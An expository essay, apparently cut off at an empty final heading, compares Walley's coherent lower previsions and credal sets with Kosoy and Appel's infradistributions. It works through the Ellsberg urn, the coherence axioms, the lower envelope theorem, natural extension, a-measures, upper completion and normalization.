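# Infradistributions, coherent lower previsions and credal sets

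## Sets of probabilities and worst-case expectation

Imprecise probability is the study of uncertainty that a single probability distribution does not capture. Ordinary Bayesian theory represents a person's beliefs with one distribution over the ways the world could be, while imprecise probability allows a set of them. Someone who knows that a coin is fair holds one distribution, with heads at 1/2, but someone who knows nothing about the coin can hold the set of all distributions, from "never heads" to "always heads". The usual, cautious way to value a bet is to take its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set.

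Two theories build on this idea. Peter Walley's theory of coherent lower previsions dates from 1991 and comes from statistics. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began in 2020, comes from artificial intelligence research, and its belief states are called infradistributions. The simplest of these, the "crisp" ones, are sets of probability distributions and coincide with Walley's objects. The rest also include measures whose total can differ from 1, each paired with a constant. It is less obvious what this addition is useful for and how much of it already existed in imprecise probability.

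Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, traces the subject back to John Maynard Keynes, who thought that some probabilities cannot be compared, and to Peter Williams, who in 1975 reworked Bruno de Finetti's betting account of probability using lower and upper values instead of single ones. Walley (1991), in *Statistical reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, developed this into a full theory. In it, a lower prevision is the highest price a person would pay for an uncertain payoff, and coherence requires these prices to be consistent with one another. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, argued that one theory could cover all the kinds of partial ignorance then being studied.

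Infra-Bayesianism started from a problem with guarantees for Bayesian learners, which usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. An agent that is part of the world can't count on this, because such a world is always more complex than anything the agent can compute. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa therefore wanted hypotheses that state only a property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest open. A set of distributions can express such a hypothesis. They report that they came to the idea independently and found the literature on imprecise probability afterwards. They regard two parts of their work as new, the extra data attached to the sets, which they needed for updating, and the connection to reinforcement learning.

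### The urn

Let X be the set of states, the ways the world could turn out. A gamble is a bounded function f from X to the real numbers. It pays f(x) if the true state is x, in units of utility, so that a tenth unit is worth as much as a first. A unit bet on an event is the gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under a distribution P over finitely many states, the expected value of f is the probability-weighted sum of its payoffs:

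E_P(f) = Σ P(x) f(x)

A set C of distributions yields one expected value for each member. The lower expectation of f is the smallest of them:

h(f) = min { E_P(f) : P in C }

If no member of C attains the smallest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place. The upper expectation is the largest expected value. It always equals −h(−f), so working with lower expectations alone loses no information.

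The running example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds ninety balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody has disclosed. Someone draws one ball at random. Red has probability 1/3, black has an unknown probability p between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the remaining 2/3 − p. The belief state is the set of all these distributions, one for each p, and the expected value of a gamble is

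f(red)/3 + p f(black) + (2/3 − p) f(yellow).

As p rises this expression moves in a straight line, so its lowest value lies at one end of the range. At p = 0 the whole undisclosed share is yellow, and at p = 2/3 it is all black. Hence

h(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) min { f(black), f(yellow) }.

In effect the sixty unknown balls all take whichever of the two colours pays less. Four unit bets show what this does.

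| Bet | Pays on red | Pays on black | Pays on yellow | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 | 0 | p | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a short proof that no single distribution fits both choices. The first requires p, the probability of black, to be below 1/3, while the second requires 2/3 to exceed 1 − p, so p must be above 1/3. Lower expectations fit both choices, since red has a lower expectation of 1/3 against 0 for black, and black-or-yellow has 2/3 against 1/3 for red-or-yellow.

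However, the experiments are not decisive. In some, the pattern was rarer than its fame suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also have a rival explanation, in which people suspect that whoever offers a bet has some advantage, and a single distribution within a model of that game can produce the same choices.

A better reason for holding a set is that it can reflect how much evidence there is. Suppose one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a second coin has never been tossed. A single distribution puts the probability of heads at 1/2 for both. With a set, the probabilities can span a narrow range for the first coin and run from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single distributions reply that their account also captures the difference, because the next toss will barely change the probability of heads for the first coin but will change it a good deal for the second.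 That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the first coin now, and it doesn't let anyone decline both sides of a bet. If one side of a gamble has expected value e, the other has −e, so a person with a single distribution must find at least one side acceptable.

A uniform distribution does not solve the problem either, because which distribution is uniform depends on how one describes the quantity. For example, the time that ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to the rate at which it falls, so a uniform distribution over one is not uniform over the other, although both describe essentially the same thing. The set of all distributions is the same under either description.

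The set can be wide because the evidence conflicts, so its width does not measure how little evidence there is. For example, two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other about a coin supply plenty of evidence but still leave a wide interval.

### Properties of a worst-case value

A functional, such as h, assigns a number to every gamble. Both theories use properties of functionals to describe belief states, and five of these properties recur. A functional is monotone if a gamble that always pays at least as much as another has at least as high a value. It is concave if the value of a mixture of two gambles is at least the same mixture of their values. It is positively homogeneous if multiplying a gamble's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its value by the same number. It is superadditive if the value of a sum of gambles is at least the sum of their values, and constant-additive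 if adding a sure payment to a gamble changes its value by exactly that amount.

| Property | Condition | On the urn |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | if f ≤ g in every state, then h(f) ≤ h(g) | black against black-or-yellow: 0 ≤ 2/3 |
| Concave | h(qf + (1 − q)g) ≥ q h(f) + (1 − q) h(g), for q from 0 to 1 | half a bet on black with half a bet on yellow: 1/3 ≥ 0 |
| Positively homogeneous | h(af) = a h(f), for a ≥ 0 | three bets on red: 1 = 3 × 1/3 |
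| Superadditive | h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g) | black plus yellow: 2/3 ≥ 0 + 0 |
| Constant-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c, for any number c | black plus a sure 1: 1 = 0 + 1 |

Every lower expectation h over a set of probability distributions has all five properties. Under one distribution, the expected value is monotone and linear, and a sure payment of c has expected value c because the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the smallest value over the set preserves monotonicity, scaling by a positive number and shifting by a constant. Superadditivity holds because E_P(f + g) = E_P(f) + E_P(g) ≥ h(f) + h(g) for every P in the set, so h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g). Concavity follows in the same way.

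The inequality is strict when two gambles have different worst cases. A bet on black does worst when p is 0, and a bet on yellow does worst when p is 2/3. Holding both bets is a hedge, because together they pay 1 on any ball that is not red, so their expected payoff does not depend on p.

Positive homogeneity requires a ≥ 0. The bet on red-or-yellow has lower expectation 1/3, but the other side of that bet, which loses 1 on red or yellow, has lower expectation −1, not −1/3. Someone who uses lower expectations to set prices would pay up to 1/3 for the bet and would want at least 1 to take the other side. At prices in between they would do neither, a suspension of judgement that a single distribution rules out.

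For a positively homogeneous functional h, concavity and superadditivity are equivalent. If h is concave, then h(f + g) = 2h(f/2 + g/2) ≥ h(f) + h(g). Conversely, applying superadditivity to qf and (1 − q)g gives concavity. Without homogeneity, a functional can be concave but not superadditive. For example, let h(f) = min(E[f], 1), where E is the expectation under a single distribution. This functional is monotone and concave, but it assigns the value 1 to both a sure payment of 1 and a sure payment of 2, so it is not superadditive, homogeneous or constant-additive. The definition of an infradistribution requires concavity because infradistributions need not be homogeneous.

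### Closed convex sets

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The closed convex hull of a set is the smallest closed convex set that contains it. Replacing a set with its hull does not change the lower expectation of any gamble, as the urn illustrates. With sixty undisclosed balls, p can take only 61 values, from 0/90 to 60/90, but every gamble has the same lower expectation whether one uses those 61 distributions, the whole interval, or just the two endpoints.

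Adding mixtures or limits of its members to a set of distributions does not change the set's worst-case expectations. A mixture of P and Q, with weights q and 1 − q, gives f the expected value q E_P(f) + (1 − q) E_Q(f), which is at least the smaller of E_P(f) and E_Q(f). If a sequence of distributions converges, in the sense that the expected value of every gamble converges, then any lower bound on a gamble's expected value that holds throughout the sequence also holds in the limit. Miranda therefore treats convexity as a matter of convenience, since a set and its convex hull lead to the same buying and selling behaviour.

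The converse also holds, which makes the hull a good standard form. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) uses a separation theorem to show that each coherent lower prevision comes from exactly one nonempty closed convex set. Two different sets of this kind therefore give different lower expectations for at least one gamble. Such a set is usually called a credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi.

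Mixing distributions can, however, destroy independence. Suppose two events are independent under each of two distributions, and each event has probability 1/3 under the first distribution and 2/3 under the second. Under the equal mixture, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability of both is 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. A convex set that contains both distributions therefore cannot represent the beliefs of someone who is sure the events are independent but unsure of their probabilities.

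### Maximin

An agent can use lower expectations to make decisions by following the maximin rule, which is to choose an option whose lower expectation is highest. In the urn example, this rule gives the two well-known choices from Ellsberg's problem. In the infra-Bayesian posts, Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever selects the worst case "Murphy", though Murphy need not exist. If the true distribution belongs to the set, the agent's expected payoff is at least h(f), and it is higher when the true distribution is more favorable than the worst case. This guarantee is the main attraction for a theory of agents that cannot write down the true distribution, because it requires only that the set contain it.

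Other decision rules can disagree with maximin. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, contrasts it with Levi's E-admissibility, which permits the options that have the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. If the options are a bet on black, a bet on yellow and a sure 1/4, their lower expectations are 0, 0 and 1/4, so maximin favours the sure payment. But whatever p is, at least one of the bets has an expected value of at least 1/3, so E-admissibility excludes the sure payment.

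The hull also matters under Levi's rule. If the sure payment is raised to 0.4, it becomes the best option when p is 1/3, so it is admissible for the full interval. But it is never best if the set contains only the two endpoints. Assuming convexity makes no difference under maximin, but it can under other rules.

Maximin's recommendation can also depend on whether the agent evaluates choices separately or together. Consider two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each has lower expectation −10, so an agent that applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both. Together they pay 5 however the coin lands. In 2010 Adam Elga used such a pair to argue that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga later acknowledged that some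 rules do. Maximin itself forbids it if the agent compares whole plans, since accepting both guarantees 5 and refusing both guarantees 0. The infra-Bayesian posts apply maximin to whole policies, which fix in advance what the agent does after each possible observation.

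## Walley's coherent lower previsions

Walley's theory starts with the prices a person would pay for gambles. Requiring these prices to be consistent yields a set of distributions. Let K be the collection of gambles the person has priced, which can be any set of gambles. A lower prevision L assigns to each gamble f in K the person's supremum buying price, the largest number such that they would pay any price below it. If L(f) = 0.3, they would pay any price below 0.3 for f, but may or may not pay exactly 0.3, as Miranda notes.

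Selling prices need no separate treatment. Someone who sells f for c gains c − f, and so does someone who buys −f for −c, so a person should accept both transactions or neither. The lowest selling price, called the conjugate upper prevision, is therefore

U(f) = −L(−f).

A lower prevision L can express an upper limit on a probability as a buying price for the negated bet. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. If H is the unit bet on heads, these limits become L(H) = 0.28 and L(−H) = −0.7. Someone with these previsions buys H at any price below 0.28, sells it at any price above 0.7, and is not committed to doing either in between.

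Critics object that two numbers demand twice as much precision as one. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, replies that the two can be rough bounds, as 400 and 300 BC are for Aristotle's lifetime.

### Sure loss and incoherence

The consistency conditions rest on three assumptions about which transactions a person accepts. The person refuses any transaction that loses in every state, accepts any that pays at least as much as one they already accept, and accepts sums and positive multiples of acceptable transactions.

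A lower prevision avoids sure loss if no combination of its purchases loses money in every state. Formally, for any finite list of gambles f₁, …, fₙ in K and any multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0,

sup over x of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(x) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

As an example of a violation, suppose someone facing the urn assigns lower previsions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 to the unit bets on red, black and yellow. They will buy all three bets for just under 1.1 in total, but exactly one bet will pay 1 and the others will pay nothing. They therefore lose almost 0.1 whichever ball is drawn.

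Avoiding sure loss alone permits some odd prices. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* gives two examples: a gamble's price can be below its lowest payoff, and a gamble that always pays more than another can have a lower price. Someone who will pay at most 0.5 for a sure payment of 1 still avoids sure loss, because setting a buying price too low cannot make them lose money.

Coherence rules such prices out. It requires that a person's other commitments never imply a higher price for a gamble than the one they stated. In the version that Troffaes and Destercke (2011), in *Probability Boxes on Totally Preordered Spaces for Multivariate Modelling*, use, the condition adds one subtracted term:

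sup over x of { Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(x) − L(fᵢ)] − λ₀ [f₀(x) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0.

Setting λ₀ to 0 gives back the condition for avoiding sure loss. Suppose the person's lower previsions are 0.2 for black, 0.2 for yellow and only 0.3 for black-or-yellow.

| Transaction | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy black for 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Buy yellow for 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both purchases together | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
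| Buy black-or-yellow for 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both purchases minus the last | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The two separate purchases amount to buying black-or-yellow for 0.4, so a top price of 0.3 for that bet is inconsistent with what this person already accepts. Nobody can exploit them, however, because all three prices are below the expected values under a distribution that gives each colour 1/3.

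Only one bet is subtracted in the formula. Allowing any number of subtracted bets gives de Finetti's older condition, under which each price must serve for both buying and selling (Pelessoni and Vicig 2009, *Williams Coherence and Beyond*). Prices can be coherent as buying prices and also as selling prices without meeting de Finetti's condition. Miranda gives an example with four gambles on five states, each priced at 0, where buying two of the gambles and selling the other two loses 1 in every state.

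### The three axioms

The condition becomes much simpler when K is a linear space, meaning that it contains all sums and multiples of its members, as the set of all gambles does. L is then coherent exactly when, for all f and g in K and every λ > 0,

1. L(f) ≥ inf f, so the price is at least the gamble's lowest payoff;
2. L(λf) = λL(f), which is positive homogeneity;
3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), which is superadditivity.

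A coherent L must satisfy each axiom, because failing any of them directly violates coherence. For example, if superadditivity fails, buying f and g and subtracting the purchase of f + g leaves L(f + g) − L(f) − L(g), which is a negative constant.

The axioms also yield the other properties of a worst-case value. The first and third axioms give L(f + c) ≥ L(f) + c for any constant c. Applying this inequality to f + c and −c gives L(f) ≥ L(f + c) − c, so L(f + c) = L(f) + c, which is constant-additivity. For monotonicity, if f ≤ g in every state, then g − f is never negative, so L(g) ≥ L(f) + L(g − f) ≥ L(f). Concavity follows from the second and third axioms.

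These properties show that the axioms are sufficient for coherence. Suppose some combination of bets violated coherence. Then for some δ > 0 the gamble λ₀[f₀ − L(f₀)] would be at least Σ λᵢ[fᵢ − L(fᵢ)] + δ in every state. But the first gamble has lower prevision 0 and the second has lower prevision at least δ, which contradicts monotonicity.

The first axiom is hard to dispute as a demand on a rational person, but Walley says the other two are compelling only if payoffs are in units of linear utility. When payoffs are in money, a person might accept a bet in dollars but refuse the same bet in thousands of dollars, or accept two bets separately but refuse them together. Pelessoni and Vicig's centered convex previsions relax coherence by dropping positive homogeneity, but still assign 0 to the zero gamble.

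If L(f) = U(f) for every gamble f, L is additive and the theory reduces to de Finetti's. L is then the expectation under a finitely additive probability, meaning that the probability of a union of finitely many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. Ordinary probability theory also requires this for infinite sequences of disjoint events. A finitely additive probability always meets this stronger requirement when X is finite, but may not when X is infinite.

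### The lower envelope theorem

Given a lower prevision L on K, let C(L) be the set of finitely additive probabilities P that satisfy E_P(f) ≥ L(f) for every f in K. The lower envelope theorem states that L is coherent if and only if C(L) is nonempty and

L(f) = min { E_P(f) : P in C(L) } for every f in K.

One direction holds because every lower expectation satisfies the three axioms. For the other direction, we need to find, for each gamble g, a probability P in C(L) under which the expected value of g equals L(g). We find it with a separating hyperplane. The argument below assumes that L is defined on all gambles.

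Let A be the set of gambles f with L(f) > 0, those the person would pay something for. By the second and third axioms, A contains all sums and positive multiples of its members, so it is a convex cone. It is also open, because changing a gamble's payoffs by at most ε changes its price by at most ε. The gamble g − L(g) has lower prevision 0, so it lies outside A. By the separation theorem, which for infinite X is a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is a nonzero linear functional Λ that takes a larger value on every member of A than on g − L(g).

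Λ is nonnegative on A, because if it were negative at some gamble in A, Λ would take values below Λ(g − L(g)) at large multiples of that gamble. Λ takes values close to 0 at small positive multiples of any member of A, so Λ(g − L(g)) ≤ 0. Since A is open, Λ is strictly positive on it. The constant gamble 1 belongs to A, so we can rescale Λ to make Λ(1) = 1.

Adding any ε > 0 to a nonnegative gamble gives a gamble in A, so Λ is nonnegative on nonnegative gambles and must be the expectation under some finitely additive probability P. For any f, the gamble f − L(f) + ε is also in A, so E_P(f) ≥ L(f). Since Λ(g − L(g)) ≤ 0, we also have E_P(g) ≤ L(g), and therefore E_P(g) = L(g).

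In the urn example, a gamble is a point in three-dimensional space, with one coordinate for its payoff on each colour. The lower expectation is positive when f(red) + 2f(black) and f(red) + 2f(yellow) are both positive, so the hyperplanes are two planes through the origin and A is a wedge between them. The coefficients of these planes, rescaled to sum to 1, are the distributions (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3), in which the undisclosed balls are all black and all yellow respectively.

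A second separation argument shows that the correspondence is one to one. If a probability P lies outside a closed convex set C, some gamble has a lower expected value under P than under any member of C. If L is the lower expectation over C, then P violates one of the inequalities that define C(L), so C(L) is exactly C. Coherent lower previsions on all gambles therefore correspond exactly to nonempty closed convex sets of finitely additive probabilities.

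Walley warns against assuming that one member of the set is the true distribution and the person doesn't know which. He argues that in most problems this underlying distribution has no useful meaning, and that the prices justify the axioms without it. For instance, if several experts assign precise expected values to a gamble, the lowest value is the supremum price acceptable to all of them, whether or not any of them is right.

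The choice of interpretation matters most for independence. If the person's prices are taken as fundamental, two events are independent when learning about one would not change the person's lower and upper probabilities for the other. If the set is taken to contain candidates for a true distribution, the events must be independent under every candidate. Walley finds that the two definitions can give different lower and upper probabilities.

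### Natural extension

A person who has priced a few gambles has implicitly committed to prices for others. The natural extension N collects these commitments. For any gamble g, whether or not it belongs to K,

N(g) = sup { α + Σ λᵢ L(fᵢ) : α + Σ λᵢ fᵢ ≤ g in every state },

where α is any number, the fᵢ are finitely many gambles from K and λᵢ ≥ 0. The expression α + Σ λᵢ fᵢ describes a package of a sure payment and some gambles already priced. The person will pay up to α + Σ λᵢ L(fᵢ) for it, and g always pays at least as much as the package, so they should pay that much for g too.

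The urn requires only two assessments, L(red) = 1/3 and L(black-or-yellow) = 2/3. Let m be the smaller of g(black) and g(yellow). A package with λ₁ bets on red and λ₂ bets on black-or-yellow pays no more than g when

α + λ₁ ≤ g(red) and α + λ₂ ≤ m.

Its price is α + λ₁/3 + 2λ₂/3, which equals (α + λ₁)/3 + 2(α + λ₂)/3. The price is therefore at most g(red)/3 + 2m/3. Taking α to be the smaller of g(red) and m, and making both inequalities equalities, attains this bound. Hence

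N(g) = g(red)/3 + (2/3) min { g(black), g(yellow) },

which is the lower expectation obtained earlier from the set of possible urns.

Suppose g pays 3 on red, 6 on black and 9 on yellow. A sure 3 plus three bets on black-or-yellow pays 3 on red and 6 on black or yellow, which is never more than g pays. This combination is worth 3 + 3 × 2/3 = 5, so N(g) = 5. The same calculation for −g gives −7, so the lowest selling price for g is 7. Both assessments are necessary. With only L(red) = 1/3, the price of black-or-yellow would be 0, because that assessment allows an urn full of red balls.

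N(g) is also the minimum of E_P(g) over C(L). With finitely many states and assessments, the two calculations are a linear program and its dual, so one can solve whichever is more convenient.

When L avoids sure loss, N is the smallest coherent lower prevision that is at least L everywhere on K. Larger ones may exist. A uniform distribution over the three colours also satisfies the urn assessments and gives g a price of 6, but it adds an opinion about black and yellow that the person never expressed. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) defines L as coherent if its natural extension N equals L on every gamble in K.

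If L is incoherent but avoids sure loss, natural extension corrects it. For the person who priced black and yellow at 0.2 each and black-or-yellow at 0.3, it raises the last price to 0.4. No correction exists for the prices 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 that produced a sure loss, because C(L) is empty and the formula gives every gamble an infinite price.

### Why gambles come before events

Walley took gambles rather than events as basic because lower probabilities, which are the lower previsions of unit bets on events, do not determine the lower prevision of every gamble. Two coherent lower previsions can agree on every event and still assign different prices to some other gamble. In ordinary probability theory one can start from events, because the probabilities of all events determine the expected value of every gamble.

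Prices for gambles can also express judgements other than bounds on the probabilities of single events. Wheeler translates "E is at least as probable as F" into a willingness to accept the gamble E − F, which wins 1 if only E happens and loses 1 if only F happens. This gives the condition L(E − F) ≥ 0, and "E is at least twice as probable as F" becomes L(E − 2F) ≥ 0. Natural extension can combine such comparisons with numerical assessments. Walley adds that bounding expectations can be more practical, since someone unsure of a person's age may find it easier to bound the expected age than the probabilities of many age ranges.

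### What a lower prevision cannot express

In his 1999 paper, Walley identifies two respects in which even coherent lower previsions may carry too little information. His example is a coin tossed twice. Each toss is as likely to be heads as tails, but the second may depend on the first in any way. At one extreme the tosses always match, and at the other they always differ. Writing the outcomes as HH, HT, TH and TT, the lower prevision is

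L(f) = ½ min { f(HH) + f(TT), f(HT) + f(TH) }.

Suppose someone learns that the tosses matched. Any conditional lower probability for two heads from 0 to 1/2 is then coherent with L, including 1/2, the value that seems natural. The generalized Bayes rule determines a unique conditional lower prevision only when the event's lower probability is positive, and the match had lower probability 0 because the tosses might always differ.

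The other gap concerns preference. Let f pay 2 on HH and g pay 1 on TT. Then L(f − g) = 0, which means that the person would give up g for f plus any positive amount. L doesn't determine whether they would give up g for f alone.

Walley's remedy is to start from the set D of gambles that a person finds desirable, meaning that they prefer them to receiving nothing. D is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

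- It contains no gamble that can lose but can never win.
- It contains every gamble that can win but can never lose.
- It contains every positive multiple of its members.
- It contains every sum of its members.

The lower prevision is then L(f) = sup { c : f − c is in D }. It determines which gambles are in D, except for some on the boundary, where L(f) = 0.

For the two tosses, the most cautious set, D₁, contains the gambles h with L(h) > 0 and the gambles that can win but never lose. A larger set, D₂, also includes any gamble that at least breaks even on average if the tosses differ and makes a profit on average if they match. Both sets generate the same L. But f − g is in D₂ and not in D₁, so only D₂ contains a strict preference for f over g.

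The two sets also lead to different beliefs once the coins are known to match. Conditioning on an event means keeping the gambles that are desirable when their payoffs are set to 0 outside the event. With D₁, only nonzero gambles that cannot lose on HH or TT are kept, so two heads has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1. With D₂, a gamble is kept whenever its payoffs on HH and TT have a positive sum, so two heads has probability exactly 1/2.

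Walley argues that even infinitesimal differences of this kind can become important once the event has occurred. An event with lower probability 0 also need not be nearly impossible. The match, for example, has upper probability 1, and its lower probability is 0 only because no evidence supports it. In statistics with continuous data, every possible observation usually has probability 0.

Using a set of distributions that is not closed helps in some cases. If the distribution under which the tosses always differ is removed, every remaining distribution gives a match positive probability and gives two heads a probability of 1/2 conditional on a match. But this fails when every distribution gives the conditioning event probability 0. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) identifies sets of probabilities with one special type of desirability model, made of "strictly desirable"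 gambles, and notes that general desirability handles events of probability zero without difficulty. According to Wheeler, this is the main reason recent textbooks start with acceptable gambles and derive lower previsions from them.

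## Infradistributions: sets of measures paired with a constant

When a lower prevision carried too little information, Walley replaced it with a set of desirable gambles. Kosoy and Appel instead kept the worst case over a set and put extra information into the set's members. Each member is an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure. Like a probability distribution, it assigns a nonnegative mass to every event, and the masses of disjoint events add up, but its total mass λ can be any nonnegative number. The constant b is also nonnegative. The pair gives a gamble f the value

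m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of f's payoffs weighted by m, or an integral if there are infinitely many states. If λ is positive, dividing m by λ gives a probability distribution P, and the value is λE_P(f) + b. A probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0.

For example, suppose a casino tosses a fair coin with probability 0.8, and otherwise calls off the game and pays the player 0.5. Let f be a gamble on the coin, and let E(f) be its expected value if the coin is tossed. Before anyone knows whether the toss will go ahead, f is worth 0.8E(f) + 0.1. The measure assigns 0.4 to heads and 0.4 to tails. The constant 0.1 is the expected consolation payment, 0.2 × 0.5, which does not depend on f.

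In infra-Bayesianism, such constants arise mainly from learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the constant b as a record of the value of histories that an observation has ruled out.

A set H of a-measures gives each gamble its worst-case value:

h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

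Suppose the player knows only that the casino calls off the game with probability 0.2 or with probability 0.6. The second possibility makes f worth 0.4E(f) + 0.3, so

h(f) = min { 0.8E(f) + 0.1, 0.4E(f) + 0.3 }.

The two expressions are equal when E(f) = 0.5, the size of the consolation payment. In the worst case, the toss will probably go ahead if the gamble is worth less than that, and the casino will probably call off the game if it is worth more. No set of probability distributions over heads and tails gives this functional, because every such set gives a sure payment of 1 the value 1, and here its value is 0.7.

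### Conditions on the set

Many sets of a-measures have the same worst-case values as one another across all gambles. Convexity, closure and upper completeness select the largest of these sets as the standard form, so two different infradistributions always give different worst-case values for at least one gamble.

As with sets of distributions, adding mixtures and limits of members does not change h. If (m, b) is in a set of a-measures, adding (m, b + 0.3) does not change h either, because the new pair is worth 0.3 more for every gamble and so never determines the worst case. Upper completion adds every pair that is redundant in this way. Which pairs are redundant depends on which gambles are considered, and Kosoy and Appel published two definitions that differ on this point. The original version, from 2020, considers only continuous gambles with payoffs between 0 and 1. The later, unrestricted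 version considers all bounded continuous gambles. With finitely many states, every gamble is continuous.

A coin illustrates the difference. Each pair has the form (mass on heads, mass on tails; constant), and the set starts with only the fair coin, (0.5, 0.5; 0). The table shows which other pairs one could add without lowering the value of any gamble. H and T stand for heads and tails.

| Pair | Its value minus the fair coin's | Redundant if payoffs are in [0,1]? | Redundant for all gambles? |
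|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5; 0.3) | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| (0.7, 0.5; 0) | 0.2 f(H) | yes | no, if f loses 10 on heads |
| (0.3, 0.5; 0.2) | 0.2 (1 − f(H)) | yes | no, if f pays 10 on heads |
| (−0.1, 0.5; 0.6) | 0.6 (1 − f(H)) | yes | no, if f pays 10 on heads |
| (0, 0; 1) | 1 − E(f) | yes | no, if E(f) is above 1 |
| (0.3, 0.5; 0.1) | 0.1 − 0.2 f(H) | no, if f pays 1 on heads | no |

One pair in the table has negative mass on heads. This is harmless if payoffs stay between 0 and 1 and the constant is at least as large as the total negative mass. The gamble that does worst under a signed measure pays 1 where the measure is negative and 0 elsewhere, so it loses the total negative mass, and the constant makes up for the loss. Kosoy and Appel call a pair whose constant is this large an sa-measure, for "signed affine measure". In the [0,1] version, upper completion adds every sa-measure to every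 pair in the set. They prove that, for a closed convex set, this produces all the pairs one can add without changing any gamble's worst case.

If m is not zero, some gamble g has m(g) < 0. When payoffs have no fixed limits, m(λg) falls below any bound as λ grows. The only pairs that one can safely add to every member of a set are therefore (0, b) with b ≥ 0, so upper completion in the unrestricted version only raises constants.

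A minimal point is a pair in the set that upper completion could not have produced from another pair in the set. Take the closed convex set generated by the fair coin and (0, 0; 1), which consists of the pairs (q/2, q/2; 1 − q) for q from 0 to 1. In the [0,1] version the fair coin is the only minimal point, because all the other pairs are the fair coin plus an sa-measure. In the unrestricted version every pair in the set is minimal, and the worst-case value is

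h(f) = min { E(f), 1 }.

This functional appeared earlier as an example of a concave functional that is not superadditive. It equals E(f) for every gamble with payoffs between 0 and 1, and is lower than E(f) only when E(f) is above 1.

Only the minimal points are needed to calculate h, since every other pair gives every gamble at least as high a value as some minimal point does. Minimal points that are mixtures of others can also be left out, so two pairs are enough for the casino. Aryal and colleagues use this to make the theory computable. Their agent stores only the corners of the set of minimal points, as one can store a polygon by listing its vertices.

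### Compactness

In the unrestricted version, the measures that appear in the set must lie in a compact set of measures. With finitely many states, this only requires an upper bound on their total mass.

The bound on total mass makes h Lipschitz continuous. If no total mass exceeds K, changing every payoff by at most ε changes h by at most Kε. Without the bound, a set could contain the pairs (λP, (λ − 1)²/4) for every λ ≥ 1, where P is some probability distribution. A sure loss of x would then have the value −x − x², so the effect of each additional unit of loss would grow without limit.

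In the [0,1] version, the bound on total mass is convenient but not required, and h need only be uniformly continuous. If there is just one state, a gamble is a single number x, and h(x) = √x qualifies even though its slope at 0 is infinite.

With infinitely many states, compactness also requires that for every ε > 0 there is a compact region outside which every measure in the set has mass less than ε. On the natural numbers, a compact region is a finite set. The set of all distributions on the natural numbers, which represents having no idea which number will come up, fails this condition because its members can put their mass on arbitrarily large numbers. The condition therefore excludes complete ignorance about an unbounded quantity, which Walley's theory allows. The [0,1] version avoids the issue by considering only compact spaces of states.

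### Normalization

The last condition requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant gambles with those values. Under a pair, the zero gamble has value b and the unit gamble has value λ + b. In the unrestricted version, some pair in the set must therefore have b = 0, and the smallest λ + b in the set must be 1.

Most sets fail this condition, but one can usually rescale them to meet it. Rescaling subtracts h(0) from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by h(1) − h(0). In the casino example, h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.7, so the divisor is 0.6.

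| Chance that the casino calls off the game | Original pair | Normalized pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8E(f) + 0.1 | (4/3)E(f) |
| 0.6 | 0.4E(f) + 0.3 | (2/3)E(f) + 1/3 |

The new functional is (h(f) − 0.1)/0.6, which ranks gambles exactly as h does, so maximin recommends the same choices. Rescaling also explains how a total mass can exceed 1. A mass below 1 can be read as allowing for a chance that the experiment never takes place. The mass of 4/3, which is not a probability, means that a change in E(f) matters more under this pair than under the pair with the lowest value for a sure 1, which sets the scale.

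Rescaling fails if h(0) = h(1). In the [0,1] version, this happens only when the set has a single minimal point, of the form (0, b). The worst-case value is then b whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel compare this failure to conditioning a probability distribution on an event of probability 0.

### Why the authors changed the definition

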